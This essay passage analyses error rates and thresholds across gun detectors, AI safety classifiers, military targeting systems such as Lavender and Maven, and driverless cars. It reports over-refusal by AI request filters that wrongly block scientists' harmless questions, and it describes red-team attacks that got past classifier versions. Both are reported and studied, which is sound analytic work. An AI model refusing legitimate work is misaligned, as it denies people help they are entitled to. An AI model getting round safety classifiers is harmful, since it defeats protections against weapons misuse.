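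The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a toy gun that fools one may well fool the other. If the careful check wrongly confirmed 5% of the harmless cases sent to it, it would produce 50,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. An organization therefore has to measure the careful check on cases that the first check has flagged, not on a random sample.

Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every intrusion signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. On Axelsson's network, if recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, an event that sets off one alarm has a 1.4% chance of being an intrusion. If an independent detector of the same quality also flags it, the chance rises to 91%. However,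 waiting gives a real intruder more time.

### Gun detection in schools

Schools that use gun-detection cameras rely on people to carefully check what the software flags. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that its software flagged, according to Matthews. About 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects therefore went to the school district, and fewer than 1% of those, or fewer than 4, required a call to the police.

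The three reviewers of the alert about Taki Allen at Kenwood High School also made the right decision, but the principal reported the canceled alert anyway. The alert had gone to many people besides the reviewers. The Baltimore Banner reported 15 recipients, five from the school system and ten from the police department.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to the state's education inspector general, the principal tried to reach safety staff but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. Because it was after school hours, the school's police officer passed the alert to the local precinct. The alert became a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, although three reviewers had dismissed the image.

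Each extra recipient makes this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose every recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing on a canceled alert as a live threat. If 15 people receive each of 1,000 canceled alerts, the district should expect one or two mistaken reports to the police. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff view them in the company's app, so that everyone sees the same thing.

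The students' lawsuit alleges that the district had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district did have a procedure, but nothing in it stopped someone outside the review from calling the police. The inspector general also couldn't confirm that the district had trained its principals before turning the system on, because the district provided no attendance records.

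The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as the chip bag, and that it showed no racial bias because it considers objects, not race. Allen's grandfather still suspects bias and questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't settle either point. Face-matching software can make more mistakes about some groups even when race isn't an input. To check for bias, the district would need to compare false alerts, and how staff responded to them, across groups.

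Less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. In December 2025, a middle school in Seminole County, Florida, locked down after a system from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student with a clarinet. ZeroEyes has people verify each image, but this student was wearing a military-style costume and holding the clarinet like a rifle (News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025)). The district said its safety system had worked as intended.

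The clarinet case shows that two checks can make the same mistake when both rely on the same picture. Someone at the school could have told the reviewer that it was a dress-up day. A careful second check is more useful if it adds information that the first one lacks, but phoning the school takes time, and the delay could be fatal if the gun is real.

Gun-detection systems also miss real guns. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a classmate and then himself, firing 10 shots within 17 seconds. Omnilert's system was running but didn't detect the pistol, which the company said was never in view of the cameras using the software (Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026)). Lowering the threshold doesn't help when no camera sees the gun, and even a perfect alert might have come too late to prevent the first shots. To save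 time, a school could lock its doors and send officers at once while someone checks the image, as long as the officers know the threat is unconfirmed.

### How well do weapon detectors work?

Undark found no apparent independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapon detectors work in schools or elsewhere. Some field data exist for Evolv's scanners, which check people walking through them for concealed weapons. In a 2024 trial in the New York subway, police made 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns, with 118 false positives, CBS News reported. If each knife set off an alarm, about 9% of the alarms were right. We can't calculate the scanners' recall from the trial, because nobody knows how many weapons passed through undetected. The police also didn't say how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused a search, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons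 scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

Evolv says its scanners screen 850,000 people a day in schools. At the subway trial's false positive rate of about 4.3%, they would raise some 36,000 false alarms a day, though schools may use different settings. A search of a student's bag can resolve most of these alarms without involving the police, so a school can tolerate far more of them than it could from a system that summons armed officers.

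Evidence about misses is harder to get. IPVM, a security-industry research outlet, reported that Evolv's scanners detected 92% of very small pistols in one test, and that the public version of the test report left out the detailed results. Police say a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through Evolv scanners in 2022 and later stabbed a classmate. A 2024 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred the company from making unsupported claims about its products.

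### Filters on requests to AI models

AI companies use classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Very few users want such help, but a single detailed answer could contribute to many deaths. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One classifier examines the user's request and another the model's answer. The developers wrote a "constitution" describing permitted and forbidden content, then used it to generate training examples. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and raised computing costs by 23%.

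Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both figures. Their final system scores every exchange with a linear probe, which takes little compute because it uses numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a small language model for a more careful check, and a weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. Fewer than 1 in 100 of those exchanges end in a refusal, so the probe can be very sensitive without inconveniencing many users.

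The team hired people to attack each version and counted the serious weaknesses they found, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. The table shows the results, including those for a rebuilt version of the older design.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals per million real requests |
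|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 18.7 | 730 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 380 |
| Two-stage version without the probe | 28% | 8.8 | 360 |
| Final version with the probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 500 |

The final version saves a great deal of computing. If the rebuilt older design needs about as much computing as the original did, the final version adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model. Most of the drop in refusals came with the rebuilt older design, which refused 0.073% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the original system. The final version refuses 0.05%, which is still more than the two-stage version without the probe.

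The evidence for better security is thin because testers found only one weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final version and five in 569,000 on the two-stage version without the probe. If the two were equally secure, testers would have found at most one weakness in the final version almost half the time. Cunningham and colleagues have stronger evidence that the probe adds the partial independence a two-stage design needs. On known attacks, its scores agreed less closely with those of the small language model than two language-model classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the small language model blocked more attacks than either did alone.

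OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that first determines whether the content is related to biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute and runs only when necessary. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of misuse, whereas OpenAI's filters by topic and so also sends ordinary biology homework to the second stage. Topic is easier to detect than misuse, but filtering by topic relies more heavily on the second classifier to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

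### Who pays for over-blocking?

A refusal rate of 0.05% includes correct refusals, so it differs from the false positive rate. Suppose 10 in every million requests are dangerous and the filter stops them all. It would refuse 500 requests per million, 490 of them wrongly, for a precision of 2%. Developers can reasonably accept that precision if stopping one dangerous request does enough good to outweigh the harm of 49 wrongful refusals.

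Whether a threat filter justifies its wrongful refusals depends on how often the answers it blocks would have led to an attack. Most people who ask for dangerous information will never build a weapon, and some could find the same information elsewhere. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 49 harmless requests for every dangerous one it blocks. If one dangerous answer in a million led to an attack that killed 10,000 people, the filter would prevent one death for every 4,900 wrongful refusals, and few people would object. If only one in a billion did, there would be 4.9 million wrongful refusals for each death prevented, and the case for the filter would be much weaker. Nobody knows the true rate, and developers have good reason to be cautious when the worst outcome is a mass killing.

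But false alarms are not spread evenly across users. Someone who asks for recipes may never trigger the filter, while a biologist who studies dangerous viruses may trigger it every day. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers they compared it with. Suppose scientists in sensitive fields send 1,000 of every million requests and receive half of the 500 refusals. The average refusal rate would still be 0.05%, but theirs would be 25%.

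Those refusals can also make everyone less safe. A vaccine researcher needs to know how a virus spreads, and a security analyst needs to know how a piece of malware works, so both may need much the same answer as an attacker. If a filter delays their work, the harm from a false positive includes the reduced safety as well as the annoyance. Developers who want to know whether their filter does more good than harm should therefore publish refusal rates for these fields as well as for all traffic.

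Under the threshold formula, the filter should also need stronger evidence before refusing a request from a known laboratory, because the request is less likely to be malicious and refusing it does more harm. A company could vet researchers and give them a higher threshold, while keeping a few absolute prohibitions for everyone. However, this would make researchers' accounts more attractive to thieves and favor established laboratories over students and independent researchers, who may have equally good reasons to ask but no institution to vouch for them.

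## How much error can a targeting system be allowed?

If an AI filter wrongly refuses a scientist's request, the scientist can complain or ask a colleague. Nobody can reverse a strike that has killed the wrong person, so an army has to catch the mistake before the strike. Its chances of catching it depend partly on whether a person or a machine decides on each target.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

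The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armies have had such weapons for decades. Crews can set the Patriot air-defense system to fire automatically at incoming missiles, because people may be too slow to respond. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a war with about 60 Patriot units, which gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. With that many chances, a system with even a tiny false positive rate can be expected to kill someone.

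A decision support system recommends targets, and a person approves or rejects them. The US military's main one is the Maven Smart System, which more than 100,000 personnel were using by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target the AI has detected, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack.

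An autonomous weapon attacks when it produces a false positive. A decision support system instead makes a bad recommendation, and how many of these lead to attacks depends on how many the reviewer catches.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

The most detailed rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't ratified it, but much of it restates customary law that binds every state. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not a civilian or a civilian object, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be one. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. The same presumption covers buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. Even an attack on a military target is illegal if the expected harm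 to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule that lawyers call proportionality.

None of these rules gives a percentage, and states interpret them differently. When Britain ratified the treaty, it said that "feasible" meant practicable in the circumstances, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. It also said that the presumption of civilian status applied only where substantial doubt remained. The Pentagon's law of war manual originally stated that customary law contained no such presumption. Under a 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

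Courts judge attackers by what they could reasonably have believed at the time. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo in 2003, it held that attackers may target a person only if it is reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant. An honest and reasonable mistake is therefore not a crime. But the information available includes a system's measured error rate, so a commander who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong needs some further reason to believe any particular recommendation.

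### Putting certainty into words and numbers

Militaries have mostly expressed the required certainty in words. US ground forces in Iraq in 2003 needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2013 the Obama administration set a stricter rule for strikes outside active war zones, which required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump lifted the rule on civilian harm for parts of Somalia in March 2017.

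Neither phrase has a numerical definition. The closest official one is in a 2015 directive for US intelligence analysts, which defines "nearly certain" as a probability of 95% to 99%. The directive is meant to make intelligence reports consistent, not to authorize strikes, but its range shows how imprecise the phrase is. Under the cost formula, 95% corresponds to a cost ratio of 19, and 99% to a ratio of 99.

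Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army officer, proposed in 2012 that targeting law borrow the levels of proof that courts use. This would replace one set of verbal standards with another, although judges have spent much longer debating what theirs mean.

Lawyers have good reasons to avoid putting a number on the certainty required. A probability of 95% might only reflect how often men with similar phone records turned out to be fighters, which is the same problem as in the example of the rioting prisoners. How certain an army can reasonably be also depends on how much time it has and how much danger its troops are in. But software that scores possible targets needs a threshold even if the law doesn't supply one, and a developer will choose it if commanders don't.

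### Bystanders

A strike can also kill people near the target, whether or not the target is the right one. Let B be the benefit of striking a real target, H the harm of killing someone the system has wrongly identified, and S the expected harm to bystanders. If p is the probability that the target is real, the strike does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H + S,

which rearranges to

p > (H + S) / (H + B).

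Suppose H is 9 and B is 1. The threshold is 0.9 with no bystanders and rises to 0.95 if S is 0.5. If S is 1, the threshold is 1, so the strike wouldn't be worthwhile even if the army were certain about the target. Because a better classifier can raise p but can't reduce S, a system could identify every target correctly and still recommend strikes that break the rule on proportionality.

The formula also implies that a less valuable target requires stronger evidence, because B is smaller. Lawyers disagree about whether an army may act on weaker evidence when the suspected target is very valuable. On a strict reading of the treaty it may not, because whether someone is a civilian doesn't depend on how useful it would be to kill them if the suspicion were correct.

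### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The report, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 of them.

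According to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of them. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the target was male, according to an extract in Longreads (2024).

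The 90% figure is a precision, so about 10% of the people marked were not what the system said they were. Applied to 37,000 people, that is 3,700. The real number could be higher or lower because the staff checked only a sample. Its exact size isn't public, but suppose they checked 300 names and found 30 wrong. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points, so the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6.6% to 13.4%. Between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 people would have been wrongly marked. A larger sample would have narrowed this range, but it wouldn't have taken anyone off the list.

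The range accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It assumes that the people who checked the names judged them correctly, and that the names added later were like those in the sample. Abraham's sources gave reasons to doubt the second assumption. They said the army changed the score a person needed to count as a militant, and that when the threshold was lower, the system picked out police officers and civil defense workers. It also marked relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. If the sample was drawn using a higher threshold than the full list, more than 10% of the list would have been wrong.

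The staff were checking whether someone was affiliated with an armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, holds that an army may attack a member of such a group at any time only if that member's continuing role is to fight. Under that standard, some of the 90% who were correctly identified may not have been lawful targets.

The officers said that the army often bombed these men at home, with their families, and that in the first weeks it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. They said the checks were short partly because the targets were low-ranking and each one seemed not to merit much staff time. Under the formula, however, an army needs more certainty when the benefit of a strike is small and the harm to bystanders is large, and in many cases no amount of certainty would be enough.

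The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It said its analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own stricter rules.

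If the military is right, the 10% is the share of leads that were wrong, and analysts had a chance to discard them. If Abraham's sources are right, it is close to the share of approved targets who should never have been on the list. The number of people killed by mistake would still be uncertain, because the army didn't strike everyone Lavender marked. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected would help settle the dispute, but the military hasn't published any.

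### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to automatically find people and vehicles in drone footage. Google, its first major technology partner, pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines what is detected in the footage with information from satellites, radar and text.

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy are from 2024. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are now out of date, since both the software and AI in general have changed a great deal. They also measure only how well the system recognizes objects. A program could recognize every pickup truck in a video and still be unable to determine whether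 the people inside are fighters.

During a 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports that two friends were driving Barakat, a farm worker, home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake, then opened a second review and never released the results. If Barakat's account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was in judging whether it was a threat.

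### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Supporters of Maven say it makes strikes more accurate and reduces harm to civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tested this with records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. The analysis compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

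| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, but the evidence for that change is weak. If civilians were harmed in 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

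Maven wasn't the only change. The March 2017 decision to relax the rules in parts of Somalia allowed strikes that the near-certainty standard would have ruled out, so it could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. About nine months of the "before" period came after that decision, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. In one 2018 strike under the looser rules, a US task force mistook a woman and a child for an adult man and killed them both. A Pentagon investigation published by The Intercept (2023) concluded that the task force had followed standard procedures.

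The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes planned with and without Maven. The analysis therefore can't show that Maven caused more deaths. It does undermine the claim that Maven reduced them, because anyone making that claim should be able to point to better results somewhere. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, finds that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

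### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and reported 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts range from about 150 to 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An official said in a March report carried by Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary US assessment had also found the United States at fault.

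The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By 2017, new walls and entrances had separated it from the compound, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them. But the analyst used a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record.

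Much of what is publicly known about Maven's role comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg report on an unpublished Pentagon review, which cited people involved in the review. They said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, summarizes Bloomberg's findings in more detail. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't flag the school. The command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist examined the site before the strike. With Maven's help, staff drew up and vetted target lists in minutes instead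 of hours.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. The staff and the company thus had different ideas of what the software was supposed to check. Each could have believed that the other was responsible for catching an old record, which would have left no one responsible for it.

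How much AI contributed remains unresolved. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but Bloomberg's sources described overreliance on it as one of several failures. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cited sources who blamed people. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Reports also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reported that it helped identify points of interest but didn't create targets directly. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed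 by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

Even if a person made the final decision, AI could have contributed to the mistake, since the person may have approved a list that came too quickly for anyone to check. Staff without Maven might not have noticed that the building was a school either, because the record was wrong before Maven used it and several reviews had missed the error. But they would probably have prepared fewer targets for the first day, with more time for each.

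The error was in the record, and no published account suggests that the software misclassified an image of a school as a barracks. A higher threshold doesn't help with such an error, and finding it required comparing the old image with a recent one. If each comparison takes an analyst an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. Unlike a missile launcher, which might move in that time, a building stays put, and planners could have done most of this work long before the war. It is therefore difficult to argue that verification was infeasible, although the order for a very large attack in the last days of February left little time for it.

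Other records may also have been outdated. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. If 1% of those targets had outdated records, there would have been about 130 such mistakes. Nobody has published the real share.

### Can any rate of mistaken killing be acceptable?

Some people argue that no error rate, however low, justifies letting a machine decide to kill. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack morality and mortality. On this view, whoever decides to kill must be able to understand what a death means and to show mercy. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be wrong to fight a war with autonomous weapons if nobody could be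 held responsible for their killings. He reasoned that when such a weapon kills the wrong person, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who couldn't have predicted it, or the commander, who didn't choose the target, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The main objection to Heyns's argument is that more civilians could die. If a machine killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, insisting on soldiers would mean accepting twice as many civilian deaths for the sake of a principle. It is also unclear how a pilot who bombs a building from several miles up shows more respect for the people inside than a machine would. Heyns's supporters can reply that we refuse to do other things even when they would save lives, such as torturing a prisoner's children to make the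 prisoner talk. But their argument applies less clearly to decision support, where a person makes the decision. It applies to Lavender if a 20-second check was the only human review before a bombing, but not if analysts investigated each name, as the military says they did.

Others think that an army should use a system if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. People do make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls a 2015 US strike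 on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children.

This standard is attractive because it can be tested, but the test has to be fair. People and software should judge the same cases, including those in bad weather and those with outdated records. For decision support, the comparison should be between people using the software and people working without it, since that is the choice an army has. The number of strikes also matters. Suppose people choose the wrong target in 4% of 1,000 strikes, making 40 mistakes. A system that is wrong only 2% of the time but lets the army carry out 5,000 strikes makes 100 mistakes, and so kills more people by mistake. Whether that is worse overall depends on what the extra 4,000 strikes achieve. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had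 conflated speed and scale with military victory.

Armies would also have to count their mistakes before anyone could say whether Maven passes Arkin's test, and they often don't. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and software that copies existing practice can repeat those errors faster.

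A third view is that a commander should set the balance between wrongful strikes and missed targets before the system goes into use. Commanders already decide when troops may open fire and how much risk to civilians needs a senior officer's approval. Setting a threshold is a similar decision, so leaving it to a developer's default or a tired analyst would give it to someone with less authority and less accountability. Deciding early also lets the commander choose without the pressure to strike a particular target on the screen. Some who take this view would go further and deny operators a last-minute override.

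Lavender shows the limits of this approach. By Abraham's account, the army approved the system in advance, after a check found it 90% accurate. But if the sources are right, the army then let the threshold move, so the error rate could change after approval. A commander's decision would mean more if it fixed the threshold, the kinds of target and the harm allowed to bystanders, and lapsed when any of them changed. Even then, commanders have strong reasons to worry more about missing an enemy than about killing a civilian, and civilians have no say. The law sets a minimum standard, but without a number it is hard for anyone outside the army to tell when a commander has fallen below it.

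## Can a very low error rate be demonstrated before use?

In the illustration for Lavender, staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, which was enough to show that the list contained many mistakes. It is much harder to show that a system almost never makes mistakes. Even if all 300 names had been right, the true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 1%, ten times the 0.1% allowed for an action that requires 99.9% certainty.

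### The rule of three

The 1% comes from the rule of three. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To derive the rule, let p be the chance of an error in each trial. The chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. We want the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Showing that a system makes fewer than one error in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without an error.

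Testers also need the right kind of trials. They can measure a system's false positive rate on harmless cases, but to measure its recall they need cases it should flag. To show that a school's gun detector misses fewer than one gun in 1,000, a tester would need 3,000 trials with a gun present and no misses. The trials must also be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3 million frames in 28 hours, but that much footage of one corridor does not amount to 3 million separate tests.

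A single error weakens the result considerably. The table uses the exact limits in *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a set of teaching notes.

| Errors seen | 95% upper bound after 3 million trials | Trials needed to show less than one error in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 per million | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 1.6 per million | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 2.1 per million | 6.3 million |
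| 3 | 2.6 per million | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 5.7 per million | 17.0 million |

The tester has to choose a row of the table before starting. A tester who plans for 3 million trials, sees an error and extends the test to 4.7 million gives a bad system a second chance to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Many good systems also fail short tests. A system that makes one error in 2 million trials has half the target error rate, but it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 3 million trials. It has about a 75% chance of passing the longest test in the table, which allows 10 errors.

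Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero means little unless we know how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm.

### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing alone can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Their examples include flight controls, where the accepted chance of failure may be one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. On average, testers would wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

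One possible way to demonstrate a very low error rate before use is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

A second approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are unrelated, at least two versions will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But different programmers can make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program, multiple versions failed together far more often than they would have if their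 failures had been unrelated.

Testing can't rule out rare joint failures either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would think the system about 300 times as reliable as it is. An organization that multiplies the error rates of a classifier and a second checker can make the same mistake.

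Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching the same target takes 1.3 years. Many classifiers benefit from this, because a computer can score stored images far faster than a camera collects them. However, the tester also needs the correct label for every image. At one minute each, labeling 3 million images would take 25 people a year.

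Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Mathematical proof is an alternative for some software, but it requires an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has an exact definition of what a gun looks like on camera.

### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US road crashes caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the death rate, and 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that they match the injury rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles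 per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same fleet. Even if their death rate were half that of human drivers, the test would require more than a billion miles.

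Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since driven far enough to answer part of the question. Its 2026 analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June, and compares the cars' crashes with those of people driving in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
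| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Three serious crashes give an upper bound of 7.75, so chance alone can't explain the gap if the human figure of 58 is right. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles, found 81% fewer injury crashes.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles they required. With one death, the requirement would rise to 435 million. Waymo acknowledges that it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result on deaths and doesn't report them separately. The combined category of serious injury or death can't show whether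 deaths are less frequent, because a car could cause fewer serious injuries overall but more of the rare fatal crashes.

The mileage also comes from many versions of the software, and the comparison excludes freeways and snowy cities. According to Quartz (2026), the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo collected this evidence after it began carrying passengers, so the evidence can't have justified the original decision to carry them.

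### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Testers can also use test cases to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee about future errors, rather than to measure a system whose threshold is already fixed. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this that works with any classifier, however poorly calibrated its scores are.

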